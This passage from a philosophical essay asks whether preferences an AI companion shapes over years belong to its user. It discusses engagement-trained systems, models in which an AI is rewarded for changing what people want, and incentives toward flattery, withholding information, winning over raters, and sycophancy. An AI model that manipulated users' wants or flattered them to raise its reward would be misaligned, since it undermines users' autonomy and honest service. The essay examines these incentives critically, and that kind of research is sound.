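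The effect on practical reason depends on how the companion responds when its user is wrong. A user could sharpen her judgement by arguing with a companion that raises good objections. If it agrees with whatever she plans, she gets little practice defending her choices, which may weaken the readiness to answer for herself that Westlund describes.

Ruan's August 2026 preprint, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a related argument about an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do a large share of valuable cognitive work. Economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what benefits them. Ruan argues that this evidence becomes unreliable when a system influences the wants it satisfies, for instance by learning which emotional states keep people engaged or by making it psychologically hard to leave. Ruan distinguishes satisfying wants that the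 system induced from flourishing, which the paper connects with commitments that people hold knowingly, endorse on reflection and can still revise.

Ruan concludes that companies should never use engagement as their only measure of users' welfare. The more a system can influence what users want, the more those users need disclosure, ways to reverse its effects, and measures of well-being that don't depend on their use of the product. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often AI systems create new wants.

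Ruan's argument shows that four years of daily use is poor evidence that a companion is good for its user, but it doesn't show that the companion is bad for her. A piano teacher also creates a desire for lessons and then earns money by satisfying it, and the pupil may be much better off. Ruan's contrast also combines the question of whether a preference is a person's own with the question of whether it is good for her. She could endorse a preference with full information, remain able to revise it, and still be lonely because of it.

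### The charge of paternalism

*Paternalism* is interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. Nussbaum reports that critics ask what right feminists have to tell real women what is good for them. Nora could reasonably ask the same of anyone who says she needs friends. Knutzen compares a competent adult to a sovereign state, where outsiders may interfere only with a very strong justification.

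Nussbaum replies that her goal is capability, so a government would try to ensure that Nora could have friends and then leave the choice to her. Nussbaum admits that this answers the charge only "to some extent", because her list also includes an ideal of critical reasoning that many people don't follow. Ruan argues that deferring to existing preferences isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever institutions shaped them. A company that refuses to consider what is good for its users still influences what they want by how it trains its products.

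Khader's reply is more useful in practice. She proposes that outsiders start with a minimal idea of flourishing, discuss with the person how it applies to her life, and decide together whether anything should change. A suspect preference is then a reason to talk to her. Suppose a friend asks Nora whether she would like more company and learns that everyone Nora knows is at work when she is awake. They could agree to meet for breakfast after Nora's shift. Nora could do this without conceding that anything was wrong with her preference, and she could keep her subscription to the app.

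Such a conversation could become a polite way of overruling Nora if her friend would accept only one answer. The third part of Khader's definition gives some protection against this. If Nora had good opportunities for friendship, thought carefully about them and still preferred the companion, there would be little reason to think she might be persuaded to change. Her preference would not be adaptive, whatever her friend thought of it. Khader admits that her approach has more trouble with people who really don't want to flourish. Discussion with them may end without agreement, and her theory gives much less guidance about what to do next.

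Some philosophers also think it is disrespectful even to judge that an oppressed woman isn't autonomous in a preference she endorses. Others deny that the judgement alone is disrespectful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second group seems right, since a friend who makes this judgement about Nora can still leave the decision to her.

### Whether Nora could still have friends

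In variant A, Nora had few people to befriend. Her preference is adaptive in Khader's sense if living without close friends is inconsistent with basic flourishing and she would probably want friends again once she could have them. It may still be her own, because Khader would see her as having made reasonable use of the options she had. The best remedy would then be to improve those options, perhaps with different shifts or a bus to the next town. On Brison's view, however, if Nora had too few significant options, her autonomy in preferring the companion was diminished, even if she endorses the preference and understands how she came to have it.

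In variant B, where the training favoured longer use, four years with the companion may have left Nora too unsure of herself to approach people nearby who might become friends. If so, she has lost part of her capability for affiliation. On Nussbaum's approach, the company would then have a reason to change its product, whether or not the preference is Nora's own.

Ownership in this variant depends more on the standards by which Nora judges friendship. Her companion never asks for anything, so she could have picked up the idea, without being told, that good friends never do. On a view like Stoljar's, a preference that rests on this idea isn't hers if she can no longer see that the idea is false. But Stoljar is concerned with oppressive norms, and it isn't clear that this one oppresses anybody. On Westlund's account, the preference is Nora's if she is ready to consider her sister's objections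 and answer them for herself, but not if she can only repeat what the companion has said.

In variant C, Nora decided to want friends less while possible friends lived nearby, so the preference probably doesn't meet Khader's second condition. She also has her own reasons for the decision and can explain them to anyone who asks. Her preference would not count as her own only under a theory that rules out certain preferences directly, and under such a theory a hermit's love of solitude probably wouldn't count as the hermit's own either.

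Sen, Nussbaum and Khader need only claim that some ways of living are bad even for people who are content with them. Anyone who denies that Nora's preference is her own must also claim that its content or her social conditions can make it not hers, even when she endorses it, accepts its history and knows what explains it. Someone who rejects this second claim can still believe that she would be better off with friends.

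## The view that shaped preferences can be ordinary growth

A woman who marries a birdwatcher may, ten years later, get up at four on May mornings because she wants to hear the birds. She never decided to love them, and she would have laughed at the idea when she met her husband. He encouraged her partly because he wanted company, but the love is still plainly hers. On the growth view, a preference that forms over years with an AI can belong to a person in the same way, and the long influence doesn't count against it.

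### No earlier self to protect

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) starts from the idea of a *relational self*, which also underlies relational accounts of autonomy. On this view, a person is always becoming who she is through her dealings with parents, friends, teachers and the world around her. Her preferences arise in those dealings, so she has no original core of wants for other people to alter.

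If this is right, anyone who says that an AI companion has drawn Nora away from her real wants must explain where those wants came from. Her wish for close friends may have come from a sociable mother or a happy year at school. Without the wants that other people helped to form, Nora would have no self to protect.

Like Frankfurt's argument about upbringing, this leaves open whether some kinds of influence disqualify a preference. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that the processes that form a self don't all work the same way or benefit people equally. A critic of Nora's preference therefore has to point to something in the companion's influence that a friend's influence lacks.

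Manipulation is one candidate. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) worry that talking to AI systems can change people's values without their noticing and alienate them from their own identities. They are replying to Aboodi, who holds that such shifts are not a problem in themselves but may be one if manipulation causes them. Aboodi seems right that an unnoticed change can be harmless, since the birdwatcher's wife may not have noticed hers. But a person can be alienated from her new values, in Christman's sense, even if nobody meant to change her.

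### Wanting what is within reach

Most people's wants depend on what has been available to them. The philosopher Ann Levey loves meatloaf because she grew up eating her mother's, which was excellent. Donald Bruckner wouldn't call her preference adaptive, because he keeps the term for preferences that people adjust to fit their feasible options. But he thinks preferences are generally sensitive to past choices, and he argues from this that we should presume adaptive preferences to be rational unless something counts against them.

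A person's own appraisal can count against her adaptive preferences. For Bruckner, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects. Suppose a runner injures his knee at forty, takes up swimming, and comes to like it better than he ever liked running. His preference changed because his options did, but Bruckner sees nothing wrong with it if the runner would endorse it on reflection.

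Bruckner separates such cases from the usual version of the fable, in which the fox falsely believes the grapes are sour. If the fox's tastes had changed so that the grapes really were too sour for him, he would not be making that mistake.

One objection is that people who want very little, so as never to be disappointed, waste their lives. Bruckner disputes this. Even if the objection is correct, it concerns how well their lives go and not whether their wants are their own.

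Bruckner's defence doesn't establish ownership either, because it is about rationality. If a man endorses the love of vegetables that a hypnotist secretly gave him, it could be rational for him to act on it, whether or not the love is really his own. Bruckner also admits that he hasn't settled how much reflection is enough. He thinks requiring full information would be too demanding, which leaves it unclear whether the user of an AI companion would have to know how the company trained it.

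### Working towards a value one can't yet see

The American philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in how people come to value something new. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes changing oneself from being changed. A person changes herself when she responds to what she takes to be a reason to be different. Someone who cultivates an accent to sound sophisticated is changing herself, whereas someone who gradually loses her accent while living abroad is being changed.

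People can change themselves to serve a value they already have, which Callard calls *self-cultivation*. She already valued hospitality when she gave up vegetarianism, which she did because she thought a good guest should enjoy the meat dishes her Hungarian relatives cooked. In *aspiration*, a person works towards a value that she can't yet properly appreciate. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and through this work she began to see the value of classics.

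A new preference can therefore be a person's own achievement even if her earlier preferences gave her no reason to acquire it, and even if she needed help. Callard argues that aspirants need mentors because they have only a weak grasp of what they are after. Her best teacher often answered her in class with "Another sentence", and Callard would find that she had more to say. The teacher helped change what she valued without telling her what to become.

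If a man suspects that he is missing something in Bach and spends a year of evenings listening to the music and discussing it with a chatbot that asks him to say more, his eventual love of Bach would be his own by Callard's standard.

But in variants A and B, Nora never set out to value anything new. *Review of Agnes Callard's “Aspiration”* (Thomason, 2019) describes a case more like hers. Someone gets up early to exercise because she has no other time for it. She begins to wake early on other days too, finds this useful for work, and is surprised when somebody calls her a "morning person". She may have noticed that getting up early gave her more energy, but she never aimed to become a morning person.

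Thomason uses the case of the early riser to ask how many real changes Callard's account covers. The case also suggests that people can own preferences they didn't aim at. The early riser came to like mornings because of benefits she could feel and name, and her case is the best model for treating Nora's change as growth.

Callard holds that people can aspire only to something good. On her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. Thomason questions whether this leaves room for aspirations like that of Motörhead's singer, who wanted his rock band to be the dirtiest in the world. If Callard is right, we can't say whether someone aspired to a life with an AI companion until we know whether that life is worth having. The growth view should therefore use "growth" more modestly, to mean change through ordinary experience. Such change can be for the worse, and the early riser's love of mornings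 would still be her own even if it ruined her marriage.

### Changes nobody can judge beforehand

Someone might object that Nora would have been appalled to foresee her present life before she downloaded the app. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to discount that reaction. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) calls an experience *transformative* if people can find out what it is like only by having it and it also changes what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, whether with a partner, child, friend or pet.

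Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says you will love it, but only vampires can understand why. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you don't know what being a vampire is like or what you would come to want. Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in much the same position. Some parents are surprised by what parenthood is like, but becoming parents changes them so that they welcome it.

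The earlier Nora's horror would likewise have been a judgement about a life she had never tried. This weakens Christman's 1991 test, which depends on what she would have resisted. But Paul also doubts the vampires' testimony, because Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires. Nora's present contentment could be unreliable for a similar reason, so Paul's argument undermines the earlier Nora's judgement without showing that the present Nora's is more reliable.

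Nora does have some advantages over Paul's vampires. She has presumably had friends, so she knows something of both kinds of company. She can also see people again without giving up the companion, whereas a vampire can't become human again.

### How a companion differs from a friend

The growth view relies on comparing AI systems with friends, spouses and teachers, who also change what people want. The comparison is weakest when developers train a system to increase a metric, such as the hours people spend using it.

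Friends also learn what pleases each other, but they have many aims. A friend may risk being disliked to warn someone that her new boyfriend is a bully. Training an AI for longer use rewards whatever keeps people talking to it. Schiller and colleagues point out that a system optimised for engagement could explore ways of eliciting a user's desires. Public relations firms have long had a similar goal, but an AI can tailor its attempts to each person and doesn't need staff to analyse the results or write the next message. It might keep the user's wants fixed to make them easier to predict, or exploit their tendency to change.

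This can affect ownership, because a training process that measures only time rewards replies that keep people talking, whether the conversation is good or leaving feels unkind. If Nora stays for the good conversation, she is responding to something she can recognise as a reason, as the early riser did. If she stays because of small pressures that she wouldn't accept as reasons, her preference looks less like growth. The training target makes such pressures more likely, but we can't tell from it which of them changed a particular user.

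The company's wish to make money doesn't in itself affect whether a customer's preferences are their own. Callard notes that students often go deep into debt to attend college, yet she regards the values they acquire there as their own work. The commercial interest matters more to whether the company has acted wrongly. The company may be tempted to leave lonely customers lonely, and it may owe them an honest account of how it earns its money.

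A friend can also be hurt, change her mind or stop visiting. According to Schiller and colleagues, an AI assistant doesn't have its own position as a human assistant does, because it acts entirely within the user's situation. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, adds that an AI companion has only the information its user chooses to share. It can't observe how the user treats other people or hear about her from them, so it is badly placed to correct her when she deceives herself.

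An AI companion doesn't change its mind or walk out as a friend might, but this can't by itself disqualify a preference it shaped, because the same is true of books. A reader may owe her love of the sea to a novelist who died before she was born, and the love is still hers. Unlike a book, though, an agreeable companion adapts to its user as a friend would, and it resists her much less than a friend does. On Christman's view, that affects whether a new preference is her own if she has nobody else to tell her it is a mistake. Not every AI system grows more agreeable as it learns about its user, and Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companions are.

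The company can also change or shut down a companion at any time, which leaves users open to a painful loss. This is a harm to guard against, but it doesn't make their attachment any less their own, just as a person's love for a friend is still their own when the friend may move abroad next year.

Finally, one system can shape millions of people. A teacher who takes on 30 new pupils a year reaches 1,200 in a forty-year career. Leuenberger reports that the companion app Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, about 33,000 times as many. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that people who rely on AI agents for complicated decisions may lose autonomy to whoever controls how the agents present the options. Buijsman and colleagues are particularly concerned about cultures outside the rich West, because language models tend to reflect Western values.

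These are good reasons to worry about power and about the loss of variety in what people value. They don't show that any one user's preference isn't her own. A song can be someone's favourite even if millions of others love it too. Scale affects ownership only indirectly. If Nora asks her sister whether she has changed for the worse, and her sister has spent four years talking to the same system, her sister's opinion may not be independent.

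### Nora's four years as growth

In variant A, where Nora had few people to befriend, her preference is her own if she would stand by it on reflection and it doesn't rest on a false belief like the fox's. Living in a remote town shaped her wants as the injured knee shaped the runner's. The preference can be hers even if she was wronged. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisors, warns that they can turn structural injustices into challenges for individuals. If Nora's employer could easily have changed her shifts, a companion that helps her stop minding them makes it easier for the employer to leave them as they are.

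Variant B is a harder case because the companion's replies make staying pleasant and leaving slightly difficult. If Nora would prefer the companion for its pleasantness alone, and still has people around her who might disagree, her preference is her own, just as the early riser's is. The company's profits and its other users make no difference. If she stays only because leaving is difficult, or if she now hears only from an agreeable companion, she no longer resembles someone changed by a friend, and the growth view gives no reason to call the preference hers.

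In variant C, Nora's preference is her own. She already wanted to be less miserable and changed herself to serve that wish, so Callard would call the change self-cultivation. It also fits what Elster calls character planning. The companion helped her, as a teacher or friend might have.

The growth view therefore holds only if an AI's influence resembles a friend's in the ways that matter to ownership. A user must come to want something mainly because of benefits she can recognise, and must still be able to find out if she was mistaken. People usually assume that a friend's influence meets these conditions, but they can't assume this in variant B, because the training rewarded longer use whether or not Nora had a good reason to stay.

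## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

At thirty, a man may want to write novels, and at sixty he may want only a quiet garden. Both preferences can be entirely his own. Anyone who helps him plan his savings at thirty has to decide how much weight to give what he may want at sixty. This decision is harder for the developers of an AI assistant he uses throughout those years, because the assistant may affect whether he ever wants the garden.

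The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such conflicts between earlier and later selves in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt one of his cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. But if he took up the life of a poet, he would come to dislike it. The assistant's choice affects what Derek will later want, and so whether he will object to that choice. This complicates the view that the assistant should serve his current preferences.

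Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she eats badly and ends up truly content, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

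### A model in which the judge can change

To compare the possible answers, Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model called a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP. It extends the standard model of *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard model has one fixed rule for giving out rewards. A DR-MDP has several, because a person may judge the same action differently as she changes. It has five parts:

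- **S** is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as whether Derek is writing poems.
- **Θ** (capital theta) is the set of possible states of the person's mind. A small **θ** stands for one of them, such as Derek's ambition or his later unhappiness.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the AI, which here includes doing nothing.
- **T** is the transition rule. It takes the present state of the world, the present θ and the AI's action, and gives the probability of each possible next state and next θ.
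- **Rθ** is the reward function that goes with each θ. It gives the score that a person in that state of mind would assign to an action and its result.

The AI's *horizon*, H, is the number of time steps over which it adds up rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Because T covers θ as well as the outside world, an action can change the person who will judge the next action.

People can also score actions taken while they are in a different state of mind. A sober man has views about how a barman should treat him when he is drunk, and he may disagree with those views once he is drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy scores best under every θ that could arise.

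Each θ includes a person's lasting preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate these. The man who switched to the faster train could therefore count as having a new θ, even though only his beliefs had changed.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to a baseline in which the AI always does nothing. A person's *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the series of θs she would go through in that baseline. A policy influences her if it changes that distribution in any way. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences her.

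Influence in this sense can be good or bad. A tutor who gets a boy to love algebra influences him. A chatbot that keeps him from outgrowing an interest also influences him, even though his wants stay the same.

This *inaction baseline* is hard to determine in practice. Without her companion, Nora might have joined a choir, grown bitter or downloaded a rival app. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that developers should be especially cautious about influence when they can't say what would have happened without it.

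### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a believer, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives a score of −100 to each step at which the system shows him conspiracy theories, even if he would be a believer by then. As a believer, he gives each such step +100.

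Carroll and colleagues describe another of their examples as mathematically identical to this one. In that example, doing nothing is worth +10 to the original self and −100 to the changed self, so the same values should apply to Bob.

Suppose first that Bob scores each moment by the preferences he has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, natural Bob gives the first step −100 and the believer gives every later step +100, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) over a horizon of H steps. Doing nothing totals 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher (20 versus 0), but influence scores higher over three steps (100 versus 30) and over any longer horizon. The threshold would be the same if the +10 were any value above 0 and below about 33.

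The result changes if a different Bob does the scoring. For a horizon of ten steps, the totals are:

| Who scores all ten steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories throughout | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step, starting natural (real-time reward) | 100 | 800 | Influence |
| Bob as he was at the start, when natural (initial reward) | 100 | −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he was at the start, when already a believer (initial reward) | −1,000 | 1,000 | Influence |
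| Bob as he is at the end, starting natural (final reward) | 100 | 1,000 | Influence |

Optimizing for initial reward protects Bob if he starts out natural, but if he starts as a believer, it causes *lock-in*, the freezing of his earlier preferences. If he later loses his belief by chance, the policy that scores best on initial reward will convert him again, however strongly he now objects. Asking him each year what he wants may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

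Final reward goes wrong even when the system plans only one step ahead. Converting Bob earns +100, because he scores the result as a believer, while leaving him alone earns +10. The system is rewarded for turning Bob into someone who approves of what it did. Frankfurt's view has the same problem with Huxley's citizens, whose approval is also manufactured.

One might object that natural Bob can't hate conversion very much if a few steps of contented belief outweigh it. Perhaps he should lower his score in proportion to how long he would remain a believer. But the believer could then raise his own scores to prevent a cure, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding the scores also assumes that +100 from one Bob cancels −100 from the other, and we have no obvious way to put them on a common scale.

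Maximizing real-time reward can even mean acting against the preferences of every self. In a further example, the original self and the changed self both prefer that the AI do nothing, but the changed self scores both options higher, giving 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Until the last step, the best policy by real-time reward is to keep influencing the person, because the changed self's score for influence is higher than the original self's score for doing nothing. A companion that kept its user in a permanently sunny mood could raise its reward in the same way, without improving anything she cared about.

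Derek's case reverses the ranking. Under real-time reward, the best policy is to leave him alone, since he would be unhappy as a poet. Under initial reward, it is to push him into poetry and keep him there, because his initial longing to write determines the score. The oddest result comes from final reward, under which the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last, presumably because he then goes back to longing for poetry and looks kindly on the years when he wrote it.

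### How far ahead the system plans

With real-time reward, the system doesn't influence natural Bob if its horizon is only one or two steps. A designer might therefore try to prevent bad influence by keeping the horizon short, which does help in some cases. If a kind of influence takes fifty steps, a system that trains over ten can't carry it out in training. A short horizon may also leave too little time for the gains from influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it, as happened with Bob.

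Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the original one after leaving it. If the long-run average score the changed person gives can be higher than any average the unchanged person would give, then over a long enough horizon, influencing the person earns more real-time reward than leaving them unchanged.

But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will offer clickbait, because users click immediately and become disillusioned only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

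It is also not always obvious how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video site chooses one video at a time, but bases each choice on a prediction of how long the viewer's whole session will last. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining on new data and the predictions are accurate enough, the system should arrive at the same policy as one trained to plan over the whole session. They warn that real recommenders are messier.

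The same could be true in variant B, where the developer trained Nora's companion on ratings that favoured longer use. If those ratings reflected how long people kept their subscriptions, the companion could have learned to act as if it were planning months ahead, even though it chose one reply at a time.

### Eight ways to choose between selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Besides real-time, initial and final reward, they consider five others:

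- *Natural shifts reward* uses the scores of the person as she would have become without the AI.
- *Constrained real-time reward* adds up her momentary scores, but allows only policies that leave her natural evolution exactly as it was.
- *Myopic reward* uses her present scores for the next step and ignores everything after it.
- *Privileged reward* uses the scores of one θ that designers have picked as the right one. Some theorists would pick the person as she would be if she knew more and thought faster.
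- *ParetoUD* allows a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then excludes any policy that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

The table gives the main way in which each can fail. "Paralysis" means that the AI can do little or nothing useful.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main failure | Closest view of ownership |
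|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self of each moment, about that moment | Influence | Present endorsement |
| Final reward | The last self, about everything | Influence | Present endorsement |
| Initial reward | The first self, about everything | Lock-in, and sometimes influence | Historical |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Influence, as in Derek's case | Historical |
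| Constrained real-time reward | The self of each moment, if the AI hasn't altered her path | Paralysis | Historical |
| Myopic reward | The present self, about the next step | Influence, as with clickbait | Present endorsement |
| Privileged reward | One self that designers select | Influence, or a bad choice of self | Content |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Paralysis | None |

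Carroll and colleagues designed the ParetoUD objective to permit good influence without first defining it. They imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case the selves agree on nothing, so the AI must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action passes this test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

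The matches with the views of ownership are loose. Frankfurt asked whether a person approves of having a want, whereas these scores record what she thinks of the AI's actions. A man can give the videos he watched this evening the highest rating and still wish he wanted to watch something else. Like Frankfurt's view, final reward takes a person's standpoint as it is, however she came to have it.

Initial reward resembles Christman's 1991 test because both rely on the person's earlier attitudes. But Christman asked whether the person would have resisted the change, and people often welcome the prospect of preferences they don't yet have. A student who signs up for a course on opera may hope it will change her tastes, but a system that served only the tastes she had on the first day would keep playing her pop songs.

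The two objectives that rely on the inaction baseline are also historical, but much cruder than Christman's view. They give no credit for a change for the better if the AI helped cause it. On the growth view this is a mistake, since few people would think the birdwatcher's wife should have kept the tastes she would have had without her husband.

Privileged reward fits Nussbaum's or Khader's approach if designers choose a θ because of what a person with that θ values. None of the eight objectives fits Colburn's view, because the model doesn't record whether a person knows why her preferences changed.

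### What current training methods reward

Developers rarely choose one of these objectives deliberately, but they end up with something similar through their training methods. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches between methods and objectives depend on simplifying assumptions.

Recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A therapy chatbot could end up optimizing initial reward. Suppose a developer learns what a user called Charlie likes at the outset, then trains the chatbot over long simulated conversations to satisfy those initial preferences. If Charlie started out approving of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

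Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. This resembles final reward because people judge an answer after it has affected them, and it could reward flattery or hiding information. It also resembles myopic reward because each comparison usually covers a single answer.

The raters who compare a chatbot's answers during training are often not the people who later use it. When they differ, training gives the system a direct incentive to win over the raters, and any effect on users is a side effect.

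### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana's example as identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic and then rates nudges +100, even for times when she is tired and won't want them.

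Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective based only on the structure of the model and its scores can give the correct answer in both cases. Some would object that the trainer shouldn't pester Diana when she is tired, but even they would probably be more alarmed about Bob's case.

The difference must lie in something the numbers don't measure. It could be what each person comes to want, since exercise is usually good for people and false theories usually aren't, or it could be how the change comes about. Carroll and colleagues allow an objective to depend on the whole history of states and actions, so a designer could in principle write one that rewarded honest persuasion and penalised guilt trips. None of the eight objectives does this. Those that compare the person's path with the inaction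 baseline treat an honest argument and a guilt trip alike if both move her equally far. To write a better objective, the designer would first need a theory of which changes are legitimate, and that theory can't be derived from the model.

The model also cannot directly express what people think about changing. A person in it can score the AI's actions, but not the move from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions should allow this, to include people's meta-preferences.

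This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Tired Diana may hate being nudged but still be glad to become someone who likes exercise, while natural Bob wants neither to see conspiracy theories nor to believe them. Alice's first request can also be read as a meta-preference, because she foresaw that her wishes would weaken and asked for protection. On that reading, it has a better claim to guide the assistant than an ordinary past preference, at least for a while, though a permanent refusal would be lock-in.

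Even an AI that consults a person's meta-preferences must choose which self's meta-preferences to follow. Bob the believer may be delighted that someone changed his mind, and an AI that can change what people want can presumably also change how they feel about changing. What a person said before the influence began will often be the best evidence, but it can mislead if the change is transformative in Paul's sense.

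### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence their users whatever developers do. In their 2026 framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they separate beliefs from preferences. They also separate the AI's actions from the way designers present them, so that researchers could ask whether it was a piece of advice or the layout of an app that changed someone.

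Kanwal and Tran's *bounded influence* constraint applies most directly to lasting change. It limits how far a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy can differ from those expected under a baseline policy. The gap must stay below a cap at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget.

In the earlier example, Nora's wish for human company starts at 80 and falls by 0.05 with each conversation. If it would have stayed at 80 without the companion, the gap is 5 after 100 conversations and 50 after 1,000. With a cap of 5, the companion would have to change course at about the hundredth conversation. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on a single step, but their formula measures Nora's whole distance from the baseline. It therefore avoids the historical view's problem with small steps, which a limit on single steps would share.

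The budget gives less sensible results. The sum of Nora's gaps is about 250 after 100 conversations and about 25,000 after 1,000, because every gap is counted again for as long as it lasts. A piano tutor who gives a child a permanent love of music could therefore use up far more of the budget than an app that makes him miserable for a week. A limit on the amount of change doesn't distinguish between these cases, though designers could compare an AI tutor with a human one instead of with no tutor, which Kanwal and Tran allow for. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path already reflects harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

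Another of their constraints, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on the whole course of events. But the AI will have helped shape the person looking back. Bob the believer would enthusiastically endorse what happened to him, so on its own this constraint has the same flaw as final reward. Combining it with bounded influence helps, because that keeps her later self fairly close to the one the baseline would have produced. Within that limit, the system could still change her in whichever direction made her easiest to please.

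The constraint of *inner coherence* limits how much conflict an AI may cause between a person's layers of preference. In her first year, Nora enjoys the companion in the evenings but still wants close friends. She could reduce this conflict by ringing a friend or by giving up the wish for friends. A measure of conflict alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

*Epistemic integrity* forbids a system from worsening factual errors that a person's preferences depend on. It would rule out a companion that led Nora to overestimate how well it understood her. It wouldn't rule out a change in preferences that involved no factual error.

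The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, seems the most useful in Nora's case. When a system is unsure what someone wants, or their wants are unstable, it should preserve their ability to shape their own future. A companion could help Nora keep her friendships alive while her wishes were changing, and she could let the friendships go later if she chose. Getting them back after four years of silence would be much harder.

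Kanwal and Tran call these five constraints meta-preferences, but designers would set them, and a user's own meta-preferences may be different. A man who wants to learn to love Bach wants a large change in his tastes. A recovering gambler may accept almost any change except a renewed desire to gamble. Developers who took meta-preferences seriously would have to ask people about them. The framework also leaves open how to measure preferences, where to set the thresholds and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that each of these choices involves value judgements.

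### What holding on to past preferences can cost

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a simulation to study the possible downsides of serving a person's established preferences, which may look like the safe choice if influence is so hard to regulate. The simulation runs for 10,000 steps and includes 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. The values that would best suit their society are another point in that space, which keeps moving as society changes.

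At each step, four forces act on a person's values. She explores new values at random, and her neighbours pull her towards the average of theirs. Her own experience pulls her towards the values that suit society. Her assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her, which is a running average of her past values.

Tomašev and colleagues calculate how far one person ends up behind a society that changes at a steady rate. Her lag, in steps, is (α + λ) / (λw), where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. With their default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant exerts no pull, 40 with the default pull of 0.1, and 120 with a pull of 0.5. If the assistant with a pull of 0.5 also updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would fall back to 40 steps.

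Sudden changes caused more trouble. After an extreme social shift, people whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly, while people whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed badly out of step with society. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily. In the simulation, use depends on how well the assistant's picture of the user matches the user, and the two still matched because both were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. When they added sycophancy, which hides a mismatch from the user, the trap became harder to escape.

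One proposal is that an assistant should influence its user less when she is struggling to adapt, and should update its picture of her faster. A real assistant would first have to know which values suited her society, and the researchers behind the proposal admit that rapid updates might make the assistant swing back and forth.

The simulation shows what a person loses through anchoring when they would benefit from changing. It can't show how often people would benefit, because it defines benefit as having values close to those that suit society. This measure gives a low score to a woman who resists a cruel custom and a high score to a well-adjusted citizen of *Brave New World*. Tomašev and colleagues say they intend no ethical prescription, and that resistance to some social processes may be morally necessary.

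They link their result to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued in 2019 that people with changing values should choose by weighing the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to future selves.

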